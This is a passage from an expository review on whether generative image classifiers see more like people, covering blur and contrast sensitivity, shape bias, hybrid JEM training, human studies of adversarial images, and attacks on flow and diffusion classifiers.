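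The blur has some basis in human vision, because people's eyes and early visual processing also remove fine detail. Vision scientists measure this with striped patterns. They find the lowest contrast at which a person can detect stripes of a given fineness, and the inverse of that contrast is the person's sensitivity. The contrast sensitivity function describes how sensitivity varies with the fineness of the stripes.

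Contrast sensitivity depends on viewing time. When people look for long enough, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. In a brief flash, sensitivity to fine stripes falls and the peak moves toward broad stripes, so the visual system acts more like a blur. Wolff and colleagues used a 1979 model of contrast sensitivity to predict people's sensitivity during a 200-millisecond flash, with pictures the same size as those the benchmark's participants saw. The Gaussian blur that best fits this prediction has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest error consistency.

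They then used the predicted sensitivity itself as the filter, which gave an error consistency of 0.365. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the filter works about as well as the Gaussian blur, even though the sensitivity function comes from separate experiments with stripes done decades earlier. They had chosen the width of the blur by trying several on the benchmark.

The explanation applies to brief viewing. With more time, human sensitivity no longer resembles a simple blur. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, and they note that people would then make few errors, many from lapses of attention, which would make error consistency hard to interpret. They also acknowledge that error consistency is a noisy measure. They did not check whether blurring makes a network's internal responses more like the brain's.

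Human studies of adversarial images differ in how far they fall within these limits. Gaziv and colleagues showed their perturbed photographs for 200 milliseconds, so the argument about contrast sensitivity should apply fairly well there. Veerabadran and colleagues found their small forced-choice bias with pictures that stayed on the screen until people answered, so a theory of brief flashes applies less to that result.

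### What the shrinking leaves unexplained

Wolff and colleagues show that removing fine detail is enough to give a discriminative model scores like Imagen's, but this doesn't prove that Imagen gets its scores the same way. A direct test would run a comparable generative classifier on both sharp and blurred pictures. The closest evidence comes from Stable Diffusion and Parti, which take pictures of 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels and have shape biases of 93% and 92%. Neither model shrinks pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, so that step can't explain their shape bias.

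Stable Diffusion and Parti convert the picture into another form before scoring it, which may lose some texture, but fine detail still reaches them. Jaini and colleagues tested the models on pictures with the coarse structure filtered out, leaving mainly edges and fine detail. Imagen did far worse than people on these, as one would expect of a model with such small input, while Stable Diffusion and Parti did better than Imagen. These two models can evidently use fine detail, yet they still answer by shape when shape and texture conflict.

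The shrinking explains the error consistency better than it explains the shape bias. Of the three models, only Imagen makes unusually human-like errors, and only Imagen uses such small pictures. All three have the shape bias, so it needs another cause.

Noise is one candidate, at least for the diffusion models, which add noise to a picture before they reconstruct it. In natural photographs, the power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², while random pixel noise has the same power at every frequency. If S is a constant for the photograph and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then the noise overtakes the picture where

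S/f² = σ², or f = √S/σ

Detail finer than this is mostly lost in the noise. Doubling the noise halves the spatial frequency above which detail is lost, so noise removes texture before shape, much as blur does. Jaini and colleagues suspected such an effect before the work on blurring. Across 60 models, they found a correlation of 0.59 between accuracy on blurred pictures and shape bias. They then trained a ResNet-50 with diffusion-style noise, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding the noise at test time as well raised it to 78%.

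This ResNet-50 is still discriminative, so noise can produce a large shape bias without generative modelling. But noise at test time also lowered its accuracy from 57% to 43% and its error consistency with people from 0.24 to 0.18, below the ordinary network's 0.21. A network can therefore gain a shape bias like people's even as its errors become less like theirs.

Noise can't explain Parti's likeness to people, because Parti isn't a diffusion model and adds none. Its language training or its caption may contribute, since the captions strongly affected CLIP. The scoring rule may also matter. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) traces biases of diffusion classifiers to how they score reconstructions. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models also differ in size, training data and language component, so they can't attribute the results to any single factor.

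### One network with eleven balances

The best way to deal with so many differences is to hold everything fixed except the training objective. Chang Ortega and colleagues did this with JEM, whose training already combines a discriminative term, the average of log p(y|x), with a generative term, the average of log p(x). Call these L_D and L_G. The researchers maximized

(1 − α) L_D + α c L_G

The mixing coefficient α sets the balance, from purely discriminative at 0 to purely generative at 1. The factor c is there because one term can pull on the network's weights far more strongly than the other. It is the ratio of the sizes of the two gradients,

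c = ‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖

so that both terms pull equally hard when α is 0.5. The researchers trained eleven networks, with α rising in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What people did | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | judged which of two distorted patches looked more like an original, and whether a patch looked changed at all | about 0.6 |
| Gloss | rated how shiny 50 computer-generated surfaces looked | about 0.5 |
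| Uncertainty | labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, with about 51 people per picture | about 0.8 |
| Errors on distorted pictures | labelled the model-vs-human pictures | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape against texture | labelled pictures with conflicting shape and texture | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Useful regions | marked the parts of a photograph that helped them recognize the object | about 0.3 |

A mixture did best every time, but none of the six benchmarks contains adversarial images. The researchers use "robustness" to mean accuracy on images with ordinary distortions.

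The mixtures' advantage varies and is sometimes small. The network with α at 0.6 had the highest score in choosing the more similar patch, but in judging whether a patch looked changed it scored 57.5%, just below the 58.4% of the best discriminative network from earlier work. In tests of shape against texture, the best mixtures reached a shape bias of nearly 70%, well above a ResNet-50's but far below people's. Their error consistency with people was higher than that of the networks at either end of the α scale but lower than that of Imagen or Stable Diffusion.

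The gloss benchmark shows why comparisons of generative and discriminative training should use the same network. Earlier researchers found that a generative model predicted people's judgments of shininess better than a discriminative one, and took this as evidence for generative learning. But the two models also had different architectures. Within JEM, purely discriminative training came closer to people's judgments than purely generative training did, and an even mixture of the two came closer than either earlier model. So at least part of the original advantage came from the architecture.

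These results are good evidence that input resolution doesn't explain everything. All the networks on a given benchmark received the same input, yet shape bias rose steadily as the weight on the generative term increased. In the tests with ImageNet photographs, the input was a compressed code from another network, and that code alone matched people less well than the mixtures did.

The claim that likeness to people peaks at a mixture is harder to assess. Nine of the eleven settings are mixtures, so a mixture would often score best by chance. If α made no difference and the benchmarks were independent, a mixture would score best on all six about 30% of the time, or (9/11)⁶. The steady curves and the cluster of best values around 0.5 are therefore more informative than the fact that a mixture scored best on every benchmark, but most of the curves rest on only two training runs per setting.

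At the generative end of the scale, where α is 1, the network never learns from labels, so its label outputs stay random. It therefore can't do well on any benchmark that requires it to name an object. The gloss and similarity benchmarks are fairer because the researchers compared people with the network's internal features rather than its label outputs.

More importantly, a network trained only on p(x) isn't a generative classifier, which has to learn how the images of each class look. By Bayes' rule,

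log p(x) + log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y)

A generative classifier maximizes the right side, and the left side gives the two terms of JEM equal weight. A setting near the middle of the scale is therefore closer to generative classification than α = 1 is, although the factor c means that 0.5 doesn't correspond exactly to equal weights. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision needs a balance of generative and discriminative learning, but their results fit about equally well with the idea that it needs a model of each class.

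The identity is only a rough guide to real networks, because JEM can't compute log p(x) exactly and relies on short, approximate sampling. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM on the right side of the equation instead of the left, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%. The two objectives are mathematically equal, but sampling errors affect them differently.

Shape bias itself kept rising with α. The peak for shape against texture arises because Chang Ortega and colleagues define the best network as the one closest to people on shape bias and accuracy together, and accuracy falls when the generative term gets too much weight. They also say that their explanations for the different best values of α came after the fact and still need testing.

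### From blurred photographs to adversarial images

Nobody in this dispute attacked a model, but the chain rule predicts how blurring should change an attack. Suppose a classifier first applies a blur B to the picture x and then computes f(Bx). If g is the gradient of f at the blurred picture, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is Bᵀg. For a Gaussian blur, this is g blurred in the same way. The attacker's perturbation therefore has smoother patches instead of fine speckle.

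A Gaussian blur with a width of 2.5 pixels reduces patterns of different sizes by very different amounts:

| Width of one light and one dark stripe together | Contrast that remains |
|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.04% |
| 8 pixels | 15% |
| 16 pixels | 62% |
| 32 pixels | 89% |

An attacker using the 4-pixel pattern needs more than 2,000 times as much contrast as before, while the 32-pixel pattern works almost as well as it did.

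In the two-feature example, suppose that the visible feature s is a 32-pixel pattern and the faint feature t is a 4-pixel pattern. The accurate classifier computed 8s + 1000t. With the blur in front of it, the same classifier computes about

7.1s + 0.45t

This is nearly the same as the 8s + 0.4t of the classifier that assumed equal spreads. An attacker now has to remove s, which a person would notice. The blur made the adversarial examples meaningful without generative or adversarial training, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary images to about 2.2%.

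But the blur helps only because t is fine as well as faint. If t were a faint 32-pixel pattern, such as a slight change of brightness across part of the picture, the blurred classifier would compute about 7.1s + 890t, and an invisible change would still mislead it. So blur could explain human-like adversarial images only to the extent that fine detail is what misleads ordinary classifiers. A smooth perturbation also doesn't necessarily look like a cat, since it could be just a blotch.

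The existing human experiments mostly rule out differences in input as the explanation. Golan and colleagues compared nine models that classify digits, and all took the same 28 by 28 pixel input, so resolution can't explain why people agreed most with ABS. Gaziv and colleagues used the same photographs and architecture for an adversarially trained ResNet50 and an ordinary one, so resolution also can't explain why only the adversarially trained model's perturbations changed people's answers.

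A classifier can still discard fine detail after the picture reaches it. ABS is a good example. It compares the image with a drawing of each digit, G₄ for a 4 and G₉ for a 9, by squared distance. If an attacker adds a pattern n to the image while the drawings stay the same, the difference between the two scores changes by

(G₄ − G₉) · n / σ²

where σ is the fixed spread that ABS assumes for every pixel. Suppose that n is fine speckle, alternately lighter and darker from one pixel to the next. Where the two drawings are smooth, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, and the speckle hardly affects the comparison. ABS draws each digit from only eight numbers, which leaves little room for speckle in the drawings. Its generative design may therefore do some of the work of a blur. Adversarial training may do so as well, since Wolff and colleagues cite research in which more robust networks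 relied more on coarse detail. The blur explanation is then less a rival to the other two than a possible account of how they work.

Resolution is least able to explain the difference between JEM-20 and the Wide-ResNet, two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture. Both read the same small pictures, yet JEM-20 predicted people's ratings of controversial images much better. Noise during training could be another explanation. Grathwohl and colleagues added random noise to JEM's training pictures, with a standard deviation of about 4 brightness levels out of 255, but the Wide-ResNet came from the same training code and so probably received the same noise. Of the two models, only JEM-20 used synthetic images, and its sampling procedure adds further noise to them.

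A more serious possibility is that the likeness comes from the steps JEM-20 takes to refine each picture before labelling it. Chang Ortega and colleagues found that such steps weaken fine texture and preserve overall shape in networks with a substantial generative term. Refinement raised shape bias when α was 0.3 or more and had almost no effect when α was 0. It therefore acts somewhat like a blur, but its effect depends on what the network has learned about images. Grathwohl and colleagues found that refinement also removes adversarial perturbations. Images that misled JEM without refinement often no longer misled it after one or ten steps.

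JEM was more robust than an ordinary network even with no refinement steps, so refinement isn't the only source of its robustness. Golan and colleagues compared people only with the 20-step version, so it's unknown whether JEM's agreement with people depends entirely on refinement.

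## The view that being fooled by the same images does not show seeing alike

Researchers who credit generative inference, robustness or blur all assume that some classifiers see in a similar way to people. Sceptics doubt that the evidence shows this, because a person and a classifier can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and an experiment can make the two seem to agree more than they do.

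### From the same answer to the same evidence

Take a 4 that an attacker has altered toward a 9. The argument for likeness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The perturbation makes the classifier answer "9".
2. The same perturbation makes people answer "9".
3. So the classifier and people use the same evidence to recognize a 9.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because a perturbation usually changes many things at once and each observer may respond to a different one. In the two-feature example, suppose the classifier's log-odds for A are 8s + 1000t and a person sees only s. An attacker turns a typical A image into a typical B image, so s goes from 1 to −1 and t from 0.05 to −0.05. The person switches to B. The classifier's log-odds fall to −8 − 50 = −58, so it also switches to B, but mostly because of t, which the person can't see. An experimenter who tested only images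 like this one would find perfect agreement. If the attacker instead changes s and leaves t alone, the log-odds are −8 + 50 = 42, so the classifier still answers A while the person answers B.

Transfer between machines raises the same doubt. Elsayed and colleagues note that images made to mislead a convolutional network may also mislead a decision tree, which works very differently, classifying by a series of simple tests. Conversely, an image that misleads a network but not people doesn't prove that the two work differently. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers point out that some adversarial images don't transfer even between networks of very similar design.

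Even if people and classifiers rely on the same evidence, they may not use the same method to classify images. Perfect generative and discriminative classifiers would give identical label probabilities, and people could share evidence with either. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that their perturbations affect people because people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, which doesn't require a shared method.

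Seeing alike would also require the classifier to change its answer whenever people change theirs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) concerns the opposite failure, in which the model keeps the same label after a large change to the image. Attacks that search for small changes can't reveal this failure, and neither can testing whether those changes also fool people.

### When the altered picture really is a 9

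The word "fooled" is a problem for the second premise, because once everyone sees a 9, the classifier's answer is arguably right. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can't be defined as an image on which a model and people disagree, because then no adversarial example could fool a person. The definition needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people say. Some tasks have one, such as deciding whether a number is prime, but a perturbed photograph may not, because it is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene. The researchers therefore use the original label, and they add that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better standard of truth than people's labels.

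A strongly altered digit no longer looks like the digit that was first written. If a forger adds a stroke to a 4 on a cheque so that it looks like a 9, a bank clerk who reads a 9 is wrong about what the payer wrote, but there is nothing wrong with the clerk's eyesight. A generative classifier that answers "9" for such an image is likewise wrong only about the image's history, and a better classifier would give the same answer.

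Such an image therefore shows that the classifier kept labelling the image "4" until it stopped looking like a 4, not that the classifier shares a weakness with people. Keeping the label until then is good behaviour, but we would also expect it of any classifier that is robust in the right directions, generative or not.

The classifier's agreement with people can still be informative, and it is more informative when a less human-like model would have been less likely to agree. In an invented example, a model that uses the same evidence as people matches their answers on 95% of clear 9s, and a model that uses other evidence matches them on 90%. One match then multiplies the odds that the classifier uses the same evidence as people by 95/90, or about 1.06. On images that a rival model labels differently, the two rates might be 90% and 20%, so one match would multiply the odds by 4.5.

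The controversial digits of Golan and colleagues reveal more about ABS than its own adversarial digits do, even if people see a 9 in both, because a rival model labels the controversial digits differently. But when people agree with ABS on such an image, that only favours ABS over that rival. An untested model could match people equally well for some other reason.

### Perturbations made against discriminative networks

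People respond to perturbations made against discriminative networks as well as to those made against generative classifiers, so their response is not in itself evidence that generative classifiers are special. The effect is strong when the discriminative networks are robust, as Gaziv and colleagues found, and weak when they are ordinary.

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people with perturbations made to fool ten convolutional networks at once. To imitate the eye, they gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture more toward its edges. The attack succeeded on two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept them just as large but changed those two networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of the images.

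The pictures came in three groups: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Many people took part in more than one group, which gave 91 individual results. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report the same experiment, estimate that the real perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

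This control can't rule out that the real perturbation hides the parts of the picture that people need to recognise it. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with a condition in which neither answer offered was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of the airplane shouldn't favour either answer, yet people chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The perturbations were slightly larger here, at 40 brightness levels instead of 32. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

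Feedback in the brain may be one reason the perturbations generally stop working when people have unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues also suggest another possibility, that people remain highly vulnerable to other images, which attacks on networks without feedback don't find. If so, the failure of ordinary perturbations under long viewing is weak evidence about how robust human vision is.

Veerabadran and colleagues ran three versions of their side-by-side experiment without a time limit, each with about 390 people and perturbation limits from 2 to 16 levels:

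| How the two copies differed | Bias above 50% | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| one altered toward the picture's true class, the other away from it | 3 to 5 points | the perturbations may just sharpen or blur the picture |
| one altered toward a wrong class, the other with the same perturbation reversed left to right | 5 to 7 points | one perturbation may be easier to see |
| each altered toward a different wrong class | 5 to 7 points | people may interpret the odd question differently |

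The last version is the most convincing because the researchers asked about both target classes. People gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on whether they were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. A preference for the more distorted picture can't explain that difference. The researchers also found little sign that a few unusual pictures produced the effect.

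The effect is small, however, and people are hardly aware of it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. At the smallest perturbation limit, people scored 52% and a network scored 85.3%, which makes the network about 20 times as sensitive on the scale psychologists use for signal strength in two-way choices. Lapses of attention probably explain only a little of this gap.

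Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from two kinds of discriminative network. Convolutional networks start by analysing small neighbourhoods of pixels, while self-attention networks can compare patches from anywhere in the picture. Both kinds were trained on the same data and were almost equally accurate, at 86.3% and 86.6%. In separate tests, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention ones, which is not a significant difference.

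The researchers then compared the two kinds of perturbation directly, applying both to copies of the same picture with the same target class and the same limit of 16 levels. People now preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points. Matching the perturbations in this way looks like a template for comparing generative and discriminative classifiers.

But unlike the two-target version, this experiment can't rule out that people chose whichever copy had more visible structure. The self-attention picture was the predicted choice whatever the target class, so that preference alone could have produced the result. Perturbations from the self-attention networks did contain stronger edges, and people's choices correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. The researchers interpret the edges as a sign that self-attention networks rely more on shape, as people do.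 That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish a more human-like perturbation from a more noticeable one. A comparison with ABS would have the same problem, because part of a 9 is easier to notice than fine speckle.

### Guessing what a machine would answer

Another group of experiments used images that networks label confidently but that look strange or meaningless to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) collected five published sets of adversarial images and ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. In seven experiments, people guessed a machine's answer, and in the other they were simply asked "What is this?"

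Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than they would have by guessing. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the same data and calculated the average agreement instead.

| Images and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
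| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits: guess the machine's wrong digit | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise: machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
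| Altered 3D objects: machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The share of participants who score above chance can be large even when each participant agrees with the machine on few images. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on as many as half of the images.

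The row for perturbed digits is the most relevant to generative classifiers. The attack targeted a discriminative network and changed up to 14% of the pixels. People had to choose the most plausible digit other than the original. They chose the network's answer 16% of the time, only 5 percentage points above chance. If adversarial digits for ABS really look more like another digit, as Schott and colleagues judged by eye, people should choose the model's answer much more often on the same task with those images.

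Dujmović and colleagues also examined the fooling images one by one. In the "What is this?" experiment, a majority of people chose the network's label for only one image, a chain-link fence. That image does look like a chain-link fence, so it raises the same problem as the altered 4 that everyone sees as a 9. On average, the network's label ranked tenth in popularity. For many images, people seemed to rule out labels by colour or curvature without recognizing any object.

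Five new experiments tested whether people were making educated guesses of this kind. In the first, people chose among four labels for each of ten fooling images. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The researchers then chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For a bright orange curve, for example, the choices were the network's label, "volcano", and three others, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

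The second experiment tested whether networks and people share a general idea of some categories. A separate group of people picked the best and worst of five fooling images for each category. People agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Agreement therefore depended on the particular image rather than the category as a whole.

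How the images were made also affected how often people agreed with the network. In the third experiment, agreement on one set of fooling images for a digit network was 10.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. In the fourth, the researchers started from random pixels and followed the gradient until a network was more than 99% confident. People saw three of these images alongside real photographs of an object and had to say which of the three contained that object. They performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone had found above-chance agreement on static-like images made by an evolutionary search instead.

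For the last experiment, the researchers selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the wrong labels were random, but less often than chance when they were competitive. The networks therefore agreed with one another because of something that people didn't use, or at least didn't find decisive. However, the researchers had first removed any image that looked like a genuine example of its category. This is reasonable for studying images that only machines misread, but it also removes the images on which people were most likely to agree with the networks.

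### The replies

Firestone, who reviewed the reanalysis, argues that the 2019 study made a modest claim. The creators of the fooling images had described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and the study showed that many were not. Firestone considers it fair to support that claim by counting the people who performed above chance. If 95% of people lose weight on a diet, the diet is not totally ineffective, however little each person loses. Average agreement was also above chance in every experiment. The journal published the objections and the replies.

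Dujmović and colleagues reply that Zhou and Firestone claimed more than this. The 2019 paper described "surprisingly universal agreement" and, because people preferred the machine's first choice to its second, concluded that they could appreciate deeper features of the images. But the machine's confidence in its first choice was often above 99%, so the second was not necessarily hard for a person to rule out.

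The data support the claim that many fooling images contain some visible information about the network's label, which people can use when the alternatives are poor. They don't support the stronger claim that people and networks see these images alike. The information usually isn't enough for a person to single out the label, although it is enough for the network to do so among 1,000 categories.

Firestone also objects that when researchers choose the wrong labels by eye, other people will probably like those labels too. Dujmović and colleagues accept this risk. In their last experiment, they asked 20 people to name what they saw and used these names as a guide to the competitive labels. This makes people less likely to choose the network's label, but they would still choose it if the picture were clear. Few people who plainly see a dog would choose "cat" or "wolf". Competitive labels are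 therefore a fair test of whether people recognize an object, but too strict a test of whether they detect any hint of it.

Zhou and Firestone also argue that people may miss a perturbation because their eyes can't resolve it, even if they recognize objects in much the same way as a network. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same method produced some images on which people and networks agreed and others on which they didn't, and that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see. This is a good answer for those images but not for the static-like ones, which may contain only fine detail. Firestone cites Elsayed and colleagues' use of an eye-like blur as a sign that attacks work on people when they are designed to match early vision better. However, Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong increase in people's bias when they added such a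 layer.

### Which tasks measure seeing

A task can measure what people see an image as, what information they can extract from it, or what they can work out about a machine. Zhou and Firestone draw a related distinction, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. Neither an image network, which has to choose a label, nor a person who must pick from a list can express this difference.

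The clearest measures of what people see are free naming and rating tasks that let people reject every category. Golan and colleagues' digit ratings came from a task of this kind. Their photograph ratings and Gaziv and colleagues' nine-way choices are less clear measures, because the photograph task discouraged people from rejecting every category and the nine-way task didn't allow it.

Forced choices between two labels or two pictures measure the information people get from an image. People can score above chance without seeing the target class, as did those who felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This doesn't make such tasks worse than free report, which can miss information that people have. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) tested audio clips that a speech-recognition system recognizes as speech but that sound like noise to people. Listeners couldn't easily write down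 the words, but in forced choices they could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards. They could also complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums that the clips contained. So people who can't name an object in an image may still have evidence of it from the image.

People asked to guess a machine's answer have to reason about the machine, and a correct guess doesn't show that they see the object. In the 48-label experiments, 88% of people scored above chance with this instruction, and 90% did when Zhou and Firestone simply asked "What is this?" This suggests that the instruction made little difference, but it doesn't show that people recognized the objects. Someone given a strange pattern and a list of 48 labels may choose the least implausible one under either instruction.

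### Conditions for a fair comparison

Supporting the claim that generative classifiers see more like people do requires a task that measures what people see. A forced choice can be added as a more sensitive measure. In the equal-size test with altered 4s, people would therefore report any digit they saw, or say that they saw none.

The attacks also have to be comparable. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, which may favour features that many networks share, so comparing their attack with one on a single ABS model would not be fair. The fourth experiment of Dujmović and colleagues shows that the search method can also affect people's agreement. Experimenters should fix the number of models and the search effort in advance, and choose images at random from everything the attacks produce. If they kept only images that look meaningful, or removed all those that do, the selection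 could produce the result.

A control perturbation is necessary as well. Turning a perturbation upside down works well for speckle but less well for digits. A stroke that closes the top of a 4 would become a stray mark at the bottom, which differs from the original in more than its target. It would be better to alter the same 4 toward another digit, as in the two-target experiment of Veerabadran and colleagues. For each classifier, the effect on people would then be

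effect = P(person reports 9 | altered toward 9) − P(person reports 9 | altered toward another digit)

with both alterations at the same distance. A perturbation that is merely conspicuous should raise both terms about equally, so it would not increase the effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first probability is 60% and the second 10% for a generative classifier, compared with 15% and 5% for a discriminative one. The effects are 50 and 10 points, so the generative classifier's perturbations do much more to make people see a 9. To attribute that difference to generative modelling, the experimenters would also have to match the two classifiers on ordinary accuracy, robustness and the amount of fine detail that reaches them.

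## Whether the effect extends from digits to photographs

ABS labels digits well and resists small changes, so it would suit an equal-size test on digits. Researchers have struggled to build a generative classifier that does both on photographs. ABS's adversarial digits may look meaningful because ABS models how images arise, in which case a good enough model of photographs should produce meaningful adversarial photographs too. But the digits may instead look meaningful because squared distance happens to suit pen strokes on a plain background, in which case the effect may not extend beyond digits.

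### How little of the likelihood concerns the class

Researchers often state an image's likelihood in bits, as −log₂ p(x), which is the length of the code an ideal compression program would give the image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The classifier in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) needs 3.11 bits per number, or about 9,550 bits per picture. Naming one of ten classes takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, about 1/2,900 of that total.

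Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, argue that this makes likelihood a poor guide to class. Training on images and labels together minimizes

E[−log p(x,y)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[−log p(y|x)]

A model that ignores class and gives each of ten labels a probability of one tenth adds only 3.3 bits per picture to its loss, while a confident wrong label can add any number of bits. Better predictions of fur and grass reduce the total loss by far more than 3.3 bits. Fetaya and colleagues used a normalizing flow, a network of reversible steps whose likelihood can be computed exactly. With ordinary likelihood training, it labelled 56.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Dividing the image term by 3,072 and adding a separate classification term raised this to 83.2%, but the model then fitted the images slightly less well.

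An invented example shows how this can help an attacker. Suppose a picture of a cat on a lawn has these code lengths:

| Part of the picture | Bits under "cat" | Bits under "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| The animal | 500 | 520 |
| Lawn and fine detail | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 9,520 |

The 20-bit difference gives odds of about a million to one for "cat". But the lawn cancels out only because the model gives it the same score under both labels. If an attacker can alter the lawn so that it takes 9,030 bits under "cat" and still 9,000 under "dog", this discrepancy of a third of one percent flips the label without any change to the cat. A perfect model wouldn't have the discrepancy, since a lawn is weak evidence of which animal is standing on it, but a real model has to avoid it for every small change an attacker might try.

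Digits are much easier in this respect. As Fetaya and colleagues point out, once the digit is known, the average training image of that digit already predicts most of the pixels.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for rejecting images with suspiciously low likelihoods. For a classifier to assign 99.999% probability to one label out of ten, the image's log-likelihood under that label needs to be only about 20 bits higher than under each of the others. Log-likelihoods vary by much more than that between ordinary photographs, so a photograph paired with the wrong label doesn't have an unusually low one.

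### Two early failures

Fetaya and colleagues attacked their flow models on both digits and photographs. On digits, a gradient attack fooled the models on every image within an L2 distance of 1.5, whereas ABS had kept 80% accuracy at that distance. So being generative doesn't by itself make a classifier robust, even on digits. However, a threshold on likelihood detected nearly all of the altered digits.

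A different attack broke the detector on photographs. It starts from a real picture of another class and moves toward the original while keeping the wrong label and staying above the detector's threshold. The attack never succeeded on digits within the size limit, but on CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time within an L2 distance of 0.13. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size is less than one brightness level out of 255, which nobody would see.

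To find out why, the researchers blended pairs of real images from different classes. Blended digits were much less likely under the model than real ones, so an attacker had to cross a region that the detector rejects. Blended photographs were slightly more likely than real ones, and for all 1,179 pairs, every blend passed a threshold that rejects about a fifth of real test photographs. The researchers then put digits on photographic backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends were again more likely than real images. The detector's failure on photographs therefore seems to come from image content unrelated to the class, since the digits themselves were no harder to tell apart.

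They also proved that a generative model can be almost perfect and still easy to attack. In their construction, nearly all images of class 0 lie in a thin shell around a ball. A few lie inside the ball, along with even fewer images of class 1. The model makes one small mistake by spreading class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. In many dimensions, almost all the volume is in the shell. With 100 dimensions and a shell a tenth as thick as the ball's radius, only 0.007% of the volume is inside the ball. The model therefore assigns almost no probability to class 0 images there and labels the inside class 1. An attacker can push nearly any class 0 image inward across the thin shell, and the model will confidently mislabel it and rate it as more likely than before.

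Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a better model of photographs would help. They used a score-based model, a close relative of a diffusion model, to calculate likelihoods directly instead of through a lower bound. It labelled 95.0% of CIFAR-10 correctly, against 95.4% for a comparable discriminative network, and it correctly gave blended photographs lower likelihoods than real ones. But attacks limited to changes of 8 brightness levels, or to an L2 distance of 0.5, misled it on all 216 pictures they tried, so fixing the problem with blends had not made the classifier robust.

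They suggest two reasons why ABS did better. One is that squared distance is a useful measure of similarity between digits but matches human perception poorly on photographs. The other is that ABS describes each digit with a handful of numbers, while their model's internal code is as large as the picture. Both reasons concern the design of ABS more than generative classification itself. They also noticed that blurring a photograph usually raised its likelihood even as the classifier's accuracy fell, so the likelihood partly measures how smooth a picture is.

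### Diffusion classifiers under attack

The results improved when researchers scored each class by how well a diffusion model predicts added noise. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked such a classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. They also built a second version, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, which first adjusts the picture in five small steps toward higher p(x), changing no pixel by more than 8 levels. The table gives the accuracy they report for these and several other classifiers.

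| CIFAR-10 classifier | Type | No attack | L-infinity, 8 levels | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based (Zimmermann and colleagues) | generative | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | hybrid | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Diffusion classifier | generative | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Diffusion classifier with refinement | generative | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | discriminative | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
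| Adversarially trained, L2 | discriminative | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% |

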